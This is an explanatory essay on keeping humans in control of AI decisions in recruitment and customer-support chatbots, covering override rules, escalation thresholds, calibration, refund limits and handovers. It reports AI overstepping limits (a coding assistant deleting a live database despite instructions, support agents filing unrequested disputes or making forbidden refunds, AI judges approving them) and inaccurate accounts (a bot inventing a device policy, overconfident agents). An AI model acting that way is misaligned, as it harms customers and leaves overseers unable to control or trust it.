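Surati and colleagues interviewed only people who already used generative AI, and relied on what they remembered and chose to disclose. The interviews show how recruiters can lose control, but not how often that loss changes who gets hired. They also raise a problem for any design that depends on recruiters' judgement. One junior recruiter worried about being unable to do the job without ChatGPT, and several others had fallen back on gut instinct and "vibe checks" when résumés looked suspiciously polished. Those recruiters might override an AI quite often without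 improving its decisions.

### Who may overturn the score, and whether they must explain

The reviewer needs the authority to change a result, but the employer still has to decide whether one recruiter can overturn a score alone.

One reason to require a second opinion on overrides is that managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test tended to hire people who left sooner. But recruiters will make fewer overrides, including good ones, if they have to persuade a colleague each time. Wrongly advancing a low scorer wastes an interview, while wrongly dropping a high scorer can deprive that person of the job. It therefore seems sensible to let any reviewer advance an applicant alone but require a second opinion before dropping someone the tool shortlisted.

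A second reviewer, if there is one, should be the employer's best judge of applicants. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, a weak first judge gained 17 percentage points in accuracy over ordinary AI advice when a strong judge broke the ties, but lost about one point when another weak judge did. Only disputed files reach the second reviewer, so a senior recruiter can cover more applicants in that role than as the first reviewer.

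Many systems would ask recruiters for reasons only when they disagree with the tool, which makes agreeing the easiest option, especially late in the afternoon. An employer that wants reasons should ask for one short sentence on every reviewed file, whatever the recruiter decides. At 15 seconds each, reasons for 200 files would take 50 minutes. Surati and colleagues suggest having recruiters explain their gut feelings, in line with earlier advice to have people state their reasoning before they see automated content. A reason written before the recruiter sees the tool's explanation can't paraphrase it, and "didn't seem like a fit" is easier to challenge once it's in writing.

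### Time, incentives and blame

Four minutes is an average, and a reviewer should be free to spend one minute on a clear case and ten on a difficult one. Managers also have to schedule enough time for the review. If a manager hands over the 200 shuffled files at 1 p.m. and wants them back by 5, the recruiter has 72 seconds for each. Even Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per vacancy during busy periods.

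Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why a sensible person might follow an AI that is *less* accurate than they are. Let *A* be the AI's chance of being right and *H* the person's chance if they work the case out themselves. *E* is the effort that takes, *R* is the reward for a correct decision and *L* is the loss from a wrong one. The person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

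*A* ≥ *H* − *E* / (*R* + *L*).

Suppose a recruiter who reads the file is right 85% of the time, *E* is 0.2, and *R* and *L* are both 1. The threshold is then 0.75, so a recruiter whose tool is right 80% of the time will follow it, even though reading the file would give a better decision. Tripling *R* and *L*, or cutting *E* to a third, raises the threshold to about 0.82 and makes reading worthwhile. The earlier model of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel" had a similar trade-off between effort and accuracy, but this one also includes the employer's rewards and penalties.

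Holstein and colleagues tested three pay schemes on 180 people who labelled 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. Another earned three pence plus a three-pence bonus for each image they solved correctly themselves, and people gamed that bonus. The third group got a six-pence bonus, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. This bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results.

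An employer can't easily copy this, because it takes months to learn whether a hire was right, and the employer may never learn whether a rejection was. Seeded cases, which have known answers, could partly solve this problem. A bonus for each override would be a mistake, since it rewards disagreement whether or not the recruiter is right. It is safer to make careful review easier, which the employer can do by putting the full application on the same screen as the decision buttons and no longer ranking recruiters by how many files they review per hour.

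Ordinary workplace incentives mostly discourage overrides. A hiring manager will notice if a recruiter advances a low scorer who then interviews badly, but nobody will notice if the recruiter lets the tool reject someone excellent. Some employers also press staff to use AI. One recruiter in the interview study said that using AI to be more productive would be a corporate goal for every department the following year, and frequent disagreement with the tool could look like resistance there. In 2019, the ICO already wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

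The reviewer can also end up with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that they could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, yet still felt in control because "I am still the responsible one". The recruiter was treating responsibility for the decision as evidence of control over it, despite having little.

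UK data protection law makes the employer responsible for compliance, as James and Capper point out, but a manager can still blame whoever clicked "reject". Employers should record who chose the tool, approved the rubric and set the deadline, as well as who reviewed the file. They should also let reviewers pause a recruitment drive if files arrive faster than anyone can read them. A reviewer who can't pause the drive shouldn't be held solely responsible for the result.

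### When a rejected applicant objects

The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that they can challenge an automated decision. Whether that helps them depends heavily on the rejection message. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the message has to say how to challenge the decision and explain that particular decision, including which factors contributed to it, rather than just repeat the privacy notice.

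Suppose a rejection message says, "Our software rejected your application, mainly because it found no evidence of team leadership in your answers." The applicant can reply that she ran a restaurant kitchen for three years, which the tool may have missed. If the message said only that her application had been unsuccessful, she would have nothing to correct. An employer can't write the more detailed message if the tool produces only a colour and doesn't record the factors behind it. Employers should therefore ask whether a tool records these factors before they buy it.

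The reviewer should have all the data the tool used, consider anything new that the applicant sends, and keep a record of the review. It would be sensible for the reviewer to read the application and the applicant's reply before looking at the score. In practice, the reviewer also needs to be able to offer the applicant a place at the next stage.

An appeal can be pointless if it is decided after the job is filled. The employer has to act on a request without undue delay and within a month at the latest, with up to two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. An employer could meet the ordinary deadline and still uphold an appeal two weeks after filling the job. In the 1,000-applicant example, 18 appeals take nine hours, so one person could finish them in a few days, and the employer could hold back a few interview places until then. The statutory code that follows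 the ICO's guidance will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

The ICO also wants employers to monitor the outcomes, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the tool. If the reviewer reverses six of the 18 rejections, and four of the six involved leadership experience outside an office, the employer should also review everyone else the tool rejected for the same reason, including those who never complained.

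## Deciding when a support chatbot should escalate

Nobody reads a chatbot's reply before the customer does, so the deployer has to decide in advance which conversations will go to a person. Kustomer's *Chatbot Escalation*, a guide from a company that sells support software, lists the usual triggers: an explicit request for a person, a high-stakes topic, repeated failed attempts, negative customer sentiment and low chatbot confidence. Most systems use several, because each misses cases that another can catch.

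### An explicit request

The simplest detector checks for a button press or a word such as "agent". It will match sentences that aren't requests for a person ("my travel agent booked it") and miss requests phrased another way ("is anyone real there?"). A language model can recognize requests by their meaning, but requests can still fail. Exxact's *Chatbot Escalation Failure*, an internal note from a seller of computing hardware, describes a customer who wrote "no I want to speak to an agent". The company's chatbot sent links to sales FAQs twice and then offered a support ticket. The note is based on one ticket, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

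*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a support system that checks the conversation for signals that a handover may be needed, rather than relying on a single keyword. It then applies fixed rules, which use a running count of earlier requests and clarifications, to decide whether to transfer the customer. This should prevent accidental transfers, but it could also make a customer ask twice. In California the 15 minutes start at the first request, so a clear request should bypass the count.

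Some customers ask for a person after the chatbot has correctly refused their request. Bain's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* argues that people who would eventually accept a human's refusal to reverse a fee won't accept it from a bot. Escalating these cases costs money without changing the result. The deployer should usually connect these customers to a person anyway, because the chatbot can't reliably tell them apart from customers it refused by mistake.

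### A listed topic or amount

A deployer can also list subjects that always go to a person, such as legal threats, billing disputes and safety problems. Software classifies each message by subject. If a rule depends on an amount of money, the software reads the amount from the order. These rules are easy to audit and don't depend on the chatbot's confidence.

The software has to keep checking after the first message, because customers change the subject. Alibaba used an algorithm to monitor whether a chat had moved on to something the AI agent couldn't handle. Wang and colleagues found that workers who took over these chats generally rescued them. Ratings and repeat contacts were not measurably different from those in similar chats that humans handled throughout, but the chats took 19% longer.

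Topic rules fail when customers describe a problem in unexpected words. "The heater smells odd" may be a safety report. Topic rules can also be too broad. If "billing" is on the list, someone who only wants to know when a payment is due has to wait for a person. Rules about amounts miss questions customers ask before a transaction. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about its bereavement policy before he bought a ticket, so a limit on refunds would not have caught the wrong answer.

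### Repeated failure

A chatbot can count how often it has asked for clarification, or how often the customer has rephrased the same question, and escalate at a set number. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, the count carries over from message to message but resets when the customer changes the subject, so a failed question about delivery doesn't count toward escalating one about passwords. Resetting the count could also prevent escalation for a customer whose problem covers two subjects, such as a lost parcel and the refund for it.

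The count also misses customers who believe a wrong answer or leave after one bad reply.

### Signs of distress

A model can score each message for frustration, anger or urgency. According to Kustomer, modern AI often escalates the moment frustration rises. But Alibaba's system in 2024 tended to flag upset customers late in the chat, after their frustration had built up. These chats took 41% longer than similar chats that humans handled throughout, customers were 6 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem, and ratings were 0.93 points lower on the five-point scale. When supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, they usually did so earlier. Ratings in those chats were 0.52 points lower, and there was weak evidence that fewer customers came back.

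These comparisons probably exaggerate the harm from late escalation. Wang and colleagues matched chats partly on how the customer felt at the start. But the flagged chats include only customers who later became upset, and many in the comparison chats presumably stayed calm. Supervisors may also have chosen chats they thought they could save. The timing is still a good reason to act on early signs of doubt.

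An earlier trigger has to rely on weaker signals, which are hard to read. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an AI agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. Automated ratings of its conversations matched human ratings 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% on qualities such as frustration and empathy. A polite customer with a stolen bank card may also need help more urgently than someone typing in capitals about a late parcel, so deployers shouldn't use tone to judge need.

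### Low confidence

A confidence threshold can catch some of the mistakes that the customer doesn't notice. Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot's answer is right, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *h* the cost of a human. Answering costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so the chatbot should escalate when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *h*.

The chatbot should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − *h*/*L*, where *h* is the cost of a human and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. If a human costs $6, the threshold is 0.90 when a wrong answer costs $60 and 0.98 when it costs $300. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if the confidence estimates are accurate.

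*L* should include the cost of correcting the mistake and any business the company loses. *h* should include the customer's wait as well as the worker's time. If a long queue raises *h* to $12, the threshold for the $60 mistake falls to 0.80.

A company can also use the formula to decide how many failed answers to allow before escalating. Suppose that, in a company's logs, a third answer solves the problem only 40% of the time after two have failed, so *p* is 0.4. Escalating to a human for $6 is then worthwhile whenever a wrong answer would cost more than $10.

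So far the human is always right. If the human is right with probability *q*, escalating costs *h* plus (1 − *q*) × *L*, and the chatbot should escalate only when

*p* < *q* − *h*/*L*.

With a human who is right 95% of the time, the two thresholds fall from 0.90 to 0.85 and from 0.98 to 0.93. However expensive mistakes become, the threshold never rises above *q*, because there is no point in passing a case to someone more likely to get it wrong. The right value of *q* is the human's accuracy on the cases the chatbot escalates. These are probably harder than average, so using a worker's overall accuracy will tend to set the threshold too high.

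#### The share answered and the error rate

A higher confidence threshold makes the chatbot's answers more accurate, but the chatbot answers fewer chats. For example, in 1,000 chats, a chatbot might be 99% sure of 500 answers, 95% sure of 300, 85% sure of 120 and 60% sure of 80. This example assumes that these confidence figures are accurate, and that a human agent costs $6 per chat and is always right.

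| Threshold | Chats answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered chats | Total cost if *L* is $60 | Total cost if *L* is $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% | $4,200 | $21,000 |
| 0.80 | 920 | 38 | 4.1% | $2,760 | $11,880 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | $2,400 | $7,200 |
| 0.98 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | $3,300 | $4,500 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 prevents 15 wrong answers and sends 300 more customers to a person, at a cost of $120 for each mistake avoided. This saves money only if a mistake would cost more than $120. Because that cost varies with the kind of request, a company should set different thresholds for different kinds.

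A confidence threshold works only if the chatbot's confidence varies from case to case. If the chatbot reported 93% confidence in every answer, its confidence would match its accuracy, since 930 of the 1,000 answers are right, but a threshold of 0.90 would not escalate any cases.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, often with an adjustment for length, gives one measure of confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that this signal exists automatically, while others require someone to ask the model for them or interpret its behaviour. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), however, token probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training data, not what anyone has verified.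 A deployer that rents a model may not be able to see these probabilities.

Prompting the model to rate its own confidence is easier, but small models in particular give nearly useless ratings. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), their ratings are close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

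A system can also generate several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains that a confident model should give stable answers, but that a model can also be consistently wrong. If a help page gives an out-of-date refund period, five answers may all repeat it. Comparing different models helps when they make different mistakes, but not when they all use the same page. Each extra answer adds to the cost.

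The last option is a separate checker. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI models reviewed attempts at difficult coding tasks. The rate of overconfident failures was 72% with a standard review and 45% with an adversarial one, which is a large improvement but still leaves many mistakes.

A model's token probabilities can be reliable when its stated confidence isn't, or vice versa, so a deployer has to test the signal its chatbot uses.

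### What overconfidence costs

A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If it is poorly calibrated, the formula produces the wrong decision about when to escalate.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $60 (*L*), a human costs $6 a case (*h*), and the chatbot states a confidence of 0.95. Answering appears to cost $3, so the chatbot answers. If it is right only 80% of the time, answering actually costs $12 a case, twice the price of a human. Over 1,000 such cases the company loses $12,000 instead of spending $6,000, while its logs record 1,000 confident answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant overestimate lowers the effective threshold by the same amount, so if this chatbot always overstates its confidence by 0.15, a threshold set at 0.90 is really 0.75. Underconfidence also wastes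 money. If the chatbot states 0.80 when the true figure is 0.95, the company pays $6 for a human to avoid an expected loss of $3.

#### Recent results on calibration

Researchers often measure miscalibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points. In the coding study, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73% and achieved 35%, while Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Checking confidence early doesn't help much. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long tasks, agents had an average confidence of 77% but eventually succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen only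 to 65%.

The agents mostly failed these hard tasks, which left a lot of room for overconfidence. The gap should be smaller in routine support, where most answers are right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant and encouraging evidence in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, partly on simulated customer service, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. In customer service, they were also generally better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, but this was not true on a test of general assistant tasks.

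Some of the apparent overconfidence in older results came from faulty test tasks. In the customer service benchmark, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors, so an agent could be marked wrong when it was both confident and correct. Calibration scores rose when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out.

Training can also help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it cut a model's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 38 points to 5, with almost no change in accuracy. But *Position* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can make calibration worse. The gap may also remain larger on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one training method reduced it from 18 points to 10 on the kinds of question used in training,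 and from 31 to 18 on other kinds.

A deployer can correct a consistent bias in a chatbot's stated confidence without retraining the model. Staff grade a few hundred past answers, and if those with a stated confidence of 0.95 were right 80% of the time, the software treats 0.95 as 0.80. Staff will need to repeat the grading after a new product launch or a change of model.

#### Letting the model choose its own threshold

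Many deployers tell the chatbot to escalate when it is unsure, which leaves the model to set the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models. They gave each model a prediction task, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told it how accurate a simple prediction rule was for similar cases. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. To find the threshold, they looked for the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time.

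GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, so it acted on predictions only slightly better than chance. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91%, and two models would have escalated more than half the time even at 100%. Neither size nor maker predicted the result. A company could therefore greatly change its escalation rate by switching to a cheaper version of the same model, without changing its instructions.

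Stating the costs helped some models. When a mistake cost four times as much as escalating to a human, GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases with no cost information, 76% when the instructions gave the costs, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. The small model Qwen3.5-9B barely improved until it had both the costs and more time to reason. After special training it chose almost perfectly, but only because the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. When they didn't, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

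These are older and mostly small models, and none of the tasks was customer support, so the exact thresholds matter less than the variation among them. It seems safer to have the model or a checker supply *p* and let ordinary code compare it with the threshold.

### Tests of support agents

The best-known tests of support agents are the tau-bench family, made by Sierra, a company that builds such agents itself. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to resolve the request using a set of tools and a written policy. The score depends mainly on whether the agent leaves the simulated company's records in the correct state. Tau-bench launched in June 2024, and Sierra's later *𝜏³-Bench* added voice calls, large collections of company documents and corrections to faulty tasks.

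The table also includes *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), a newer benchmark of business transactions that tested 16 systems on 555 tasks. The other scores come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* and Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking*.

| Test | Best system listed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom support (LLM Stats) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% |
| Banking support, March 2026 (Sierra) | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% |
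| Banking support, later in 2026 (Sierra) | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% |
| Banking support (Artificial Analysis) | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% |
| Business transactions (Cao) | Best of 16 systems | 83.6% |

Banking is harder because the agent has to find the rules itself. The average task requires information from about 19 of the 698 documents. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all four attempts for only 20.6% of the tasks, so the same customer could easily get a different result on another day. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the banking and telecom tests as legacy evaluations, and the newest models may score higher.

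The scores don't measure handovers separately, but Sierra's analysis of the banking attempts found that when customers became increasingly frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the documents again for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models kept to their original plan. Many models also did things nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the tests, reports that some of the original tasks are impossible or have more than one right answer, and that the method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are.

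To test handovers directly, a deployer needs to know whether each one was warranted. *SCOPE* uses the whole conversation to determine whether the customer needed a person, and only the final reply to determine whether the chatbot escalated. The chatbot is right if the two answers match.

A single accuracy figure from a check like this can mislead. If 3% of messages call for a handover, a chatbot that never escalates is right 97% of the time. Airbnb's figure of 97.3% correct escalation decisions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the messages needed a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* is more useful because it reports that more than 90% of its agent's handovers were warranted and that the agent made more than 90% of the handovers it should have made. Much of that testing used invented scenarios, though, and real customers are likely to be less clear about what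 they need.

### Fixed limits on refunds and other actions

An agent that can issue refunds needs limits that its confidence can't override, partly because nobody can check very high confidence thresholds. If a wrong refund costs $2,000 and escalating to a human costs $6, the formula gives a threshold of 0.997. At that accuracy, 1,000 graded cases would contain about three mistakes, which is too few to reliably distinguish 0.997 from 0.994, even though 0.994 means twice the error rate.

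The formula also treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for mistakes that share a cause. For example, one wrong line in a policy document could lead an agent to overpay thousands of customers before anyone notices.

Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, got amounts wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers persuade them to bypass a policy. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and severe violations were rare.

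The limits should be in the software that carries out the payment, because an agent may not follow written instructions. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A second AI model is not a dependable safeguard either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations and found 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change to the records. An AI judge approved at least 10 of the 11, even when given the policy, and a stronger judge approved six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did.

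A live system has no list of correct answers, so the company has to write its own conditions, such as "the order shows as returned". The check must also read the full record. Im also tried having checks approve changes before they took effect, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. The checks rejected some valid requests, apparently because the summary they received left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

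A retailer might start with limits like these:

- The agent may refund up to $50 by itself if the order record meets the policy.
- It may refund one customer no more than $100 a month, so that nobody can split a $400 claim into eight parts.
- All automatic refunds stop for the day once they reach a set total.
- A person approves anything larger, and anything hard to reverse, such as closing an account.

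The person who approves the larger refunds needs to see the order as well as the agent's recommendation, or the approval will become rubber-stamping.

Limits will sometimes escalate a case to a person when the formula would not. If a customer asks for a $240 refund and the agent is 99% sure that it is due, the expected loss from paying is $2.40, less than the $6 cost of a human. The $50 limit still escalates the case. The company spends the extra $3.60 in case the 99% is wrong. If the true figure is 90%, the expected loss is $24.

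## What happens after a chatbot hands over to a person

A company gains nothing by paying $6 for a human who can't see what has happened or can't do anything about it. Brinsa gives the example of a representative who listens to a complaint about a charge but can't refund it or find a colleague who can. The customer is no better off than she was with the chatbot, but the company's records will show a completed escalation.

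### What the handover has to carry

Support managers distinguish between a *cold transfer*, which drops the customer into the next queue without context, and a *warm transfer*, in which the first agent explains the case to the next one. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, report a survey in which customers strongly disliked cold transfers and preferred warm ones even if they had to wait longer. Cold transfers are nevertheless more common. Chatbots used to be poor at warm transfers, but a current language model can easily summarise a conversation. If customers still have to explain the problem again, the company has probably not connected its chatbot to the software its agents use.

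Suppose a company charges a customer $89 twice for the same subscription. On Monday its chatbot tells her that the second charge will disappear within three days. It doesn't, so she comes back on Friday. The chatbot finds both payments, but it can't refund more than $50 without approval, so it escalates. In a good handover, the agent receives:

- her request, which is to get $89 back
- confirmation that she has already proved her identity
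- both payment records, with dates and reference numbers
- what the chatbot tried, and why it failed
- the exact words of Monday's promise
- the full conversation, one click away.

The agent reads this before greeting her, checks the two payments, refunds the $89 and tells her when it will arrive. The case takes four minutes.

In a bad handover, the agent sees only her customer number and the word "billing". She has to prove her identity and explain the problem again. The agent doesn't know what happened on Monday, so he tells her to wait three days for the charge to disappear. She objects, but he can refund only $25, half as much as the chatbot can. He opens a ticket for the billing team, and the call ends after 12 minutes. Nobody writes to her, and she contacts the chatbot again the next week.

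Most importantly, the person who takes over from a chatbot needs the authority to resolve the problem. If a spending limit triggers the escalation, the agent needs a higher limit than the chatbot's, or a supervisor who can approve the refund while the customer is still there. The agent also needs to know what the chatbot promised, because the company may have to honour it, as Air Canada did.

The human agent needs the records as well as the summary, since a chatbot that misread the account will probably repeat its mistake in the summary. In Im's simulations, the automatic checks apparently rejected valid requests because of gaps in a summary, and a human agent working from a similar summary could easily do the same.

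### Why a busy company might hide the exit

Suppose 60 customers an hour reach the human team and each case takes eight minutes. That is 480 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep eight agents fully busy. If escalations rise to 75 an hour, the team needs ten agents. Nine can finish only 67.5 cases an hour, so the queue grows by 7.5 people an hour for as long as the load lasts. After two and a quarter hours, a new customer waits 15 minutes, the longest that California's new law generally allows for an immediate connection. After four hours, 30 people are waiting and a new customer waits about 27 minutes.

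Even ten agents aren't really enough for 75 escalations, because customers don't arrive at regular intervals and agents who are never idle can't catch up after a busy spell. The table uses the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning call centres. It assumes that customers arrive at random, that handling times vary widely around the average and that nobody gives up waiting.

| Agents | Average wait, 60 escalations an hour | Average wait, 75 escalations an hour |
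|---|---|---|
| 8 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 9 | 5.2 minutes | Keeps growing |
| 10 | 1.6 minutes | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 0.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 12 | 0.3 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

Bad handovers also lengthen the queue. If customers spend two extra minutes repeating themselves, each escalation takes ten minutes instead of eight, and 60 escalations take 600 minutes, the same as 75 good ones. The company then needs two more agents to cover the extra time.

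A manager with nine agents and 75 escalations an hour could hire two more people, or could lose 15 customers an hour before they reach the queue, perhaps by adding another menu or moving the "talk to a person" button. Losing those customers would cut the average wait to about five minutes with no new wages, and would raise the containment rate. If the company owed each of them $40, it would also keep $600 an hour that it owes them. This can happen without anyone planning it, for example if a manager is slow to fix a broken transfer button while the queue is long.

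The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, wrote in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* that chatbots were introduced largely to reduce the cost of human agents. Sundaram reports that Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer commissioner, goes further and accuses companies of hiding behind technology to "ignore customer complaints" and "stymie refunds".

*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes Amy Pollick, who lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account. PayPal's chatbot offered to connect her to a person, but when she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer. This happened four times. She spent two weeks pursuing the refund, and PayPal paid only after Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted the company. Pollick met every condition for escalation, but the transfer didn't work. An outsider can't tell whether the cause was a software fault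 or a shortage of staff.

When New York City proposed its rules against doom loops, it also cited research by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). In March, Protect Borrowers (2026) had asked the CFPB to supervise the credit card company Bilt, whose customers alleged that its AI support trapped them in loops and dead ends. Such allegations justify investigation, but they can't show how often companies obstruct customers deliberately.

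A more honest way to shorten a queue would be to offer callbacks to the 30 people waiting after four busy hours. If escalations then fell to 45 an hour, nine agents could handle 22.5 extra cases an hour and finish the callbacks in 80 minutes. This works only if a quieter period follows, because callbacks postpone the work without reducing it.

A company could also spend some of what its chatbot saves on better human service. In the model by Dada and colleagues, adding a chatbot can make it worthwhile for human agents to spend longer on a case before transferring it to a specialist, and doesn't necessarily reduce the best number of agents.

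### Why customers are reluctant to start with a chatbot

If a chatbot takes *b* minutes and solves the problem with probability *p*, and getting help from a person takes *W* minutes including the queue, starting with the chatbot takes *b* + (1 − *p*) × *W* minutes on average. This is quicker than going straight to a person whenever *b* < *p* × *W*. For example, if the chatbot takes two minutes and works half the time, and getting help from a person takes 15 minutes, starting with the chatbot takes 9.5 minutes on average, so someone who cared only about time would try it first.

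In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) gave online participants a series of choices between queuing for a human agent and using a chatbot that was available immediately but might fail and send them to the queue. Participants then had to sit through three of their choices in real time. They chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they had been minimising their expected wait.

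Dislike of AI explains little of why people avoid starting with a chatbot that may transfer them to a person. When two routes differed only in whether a human or a chatbot came first, 49 out of 100 people chose the human. But people avoided a route with a transfer even when the experimenters removed both the chatbot label and the risk of failure. They chose it in about 4.4 of every 11 decisions, although choosing it in 5.5 would have minimised their time. Adding the risk of failure made people avoid it more, while the chatbot label had a clear effect only when waits were longer.

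Even the longer routes averaged 80 seconds, so the experiments didn't test how people behave when they face half an hour on hold, where the reluctance may well be greater. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of the research, reports that people chose the chatbot less often when the stakes were higher or the interaction was more realistic.

Kagan and colleagues also tested two remedies. Showing the average total time for each route increased chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points when waits were longer, but made no significant difference when they were short. The second remedy, disclosure, had the chatbot admit when it couldn't solve a problem instead of always offering a solution. This helped when waits were short but not when they were longer. A company should probably want its chatbot to admit failure anyway, since a customer may act on a wrong solution.

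A third remedy rewards people for trying the chatbot. If it fails, they wait 10% less for a human than customers who went straight to the queue. In a simulation based on the experiments, this reduced staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%, more than either of the other two remedies alone. It seems a much better way to limit demand for human agents than hiding the option to reach one, because customers benefit too.

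#### What surveys add

A 2023 Gartner survey cited by New York City found that chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations and 17% of billing disputes, but these figures are now a historical baseline. Kagan and colleagues later asked 400 people to recall a recent support episode. Chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of requests, and human agents 79% to 87%. More than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who used a human agent.

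Gartner (2026) surveyed customers and found that 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot for their most recent problem if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used one. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A manager who hides the option to reach a person may therefore shorten the queue this month but leave fewer customers willing to start with the chatbot later.

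These newer figures don't separate returns from billing disputes, so they don't show whether that gap has closed. But the best listed benchmark scores are 99% for telecom support and 51% for banking, which suggests that chatbots' performance still varies widely with the kind of problem.

### When the agent sends what the AI wrote

Many agents now start from an AI-drafted reply. Drafts save typing, but they can also defeat the purpose of escalating a chat. In the earlier example of 1,000 chats, a confidence threshold of 0.90 sends 200 of them to people. The chatbot would answer 93% of all the chats correctly but only 75% of those 200, which is why it escalated them. If the same model drafts the replies and the agents send them unchanged, the company spends $1,200 on agents and all 50 wrong answers still reach customers.

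Agents may find these errors hard to catch because most drafts they see are fine. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about workers missing mistakes made by AI models that are usually right. Dell'Acqua's recruiters behaved this way, making less accurate decisions with the better of two imperfect AIs. Support agents may not behave exactly like recruiters, but with 30 people in the queue, they have even less reason to stop and check.

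In the double-charge case, a careless AI draft would repeat Monday's advice to wait three days. The customer came back on Friday because that advice was wrong, and now she would get it again under a person's name. The software should therefore show the agent the payment records first and hold back the draft until the agent decides what to do. The AI can then write the refund message, which it does well.

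### Four incidents and what escalation could have done

When Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022, the airline had staff who could have given the correct answer, but he had no reason to doubt the chatbot. Human review before the purchase would have helped if the reviewer had known the policy. Escalation afterwards helped much less. An Air Canada representative admitted in writing that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund, and Moffatt had to go to a tribunal to recover about C$650 in damages. The representative had the relevant facts but either couldn't or wouldn't correct the mistake.

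In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched computers. One of them emailed support, and an AI named "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Some users cancelled before a co-founder apologised and promised to label AI replies. Offering a human on request would have done little to help, because the customer could reasonably assume that Sam was human. A rule sending any unfamiliar policy question to an employee would probably have prevented the error.

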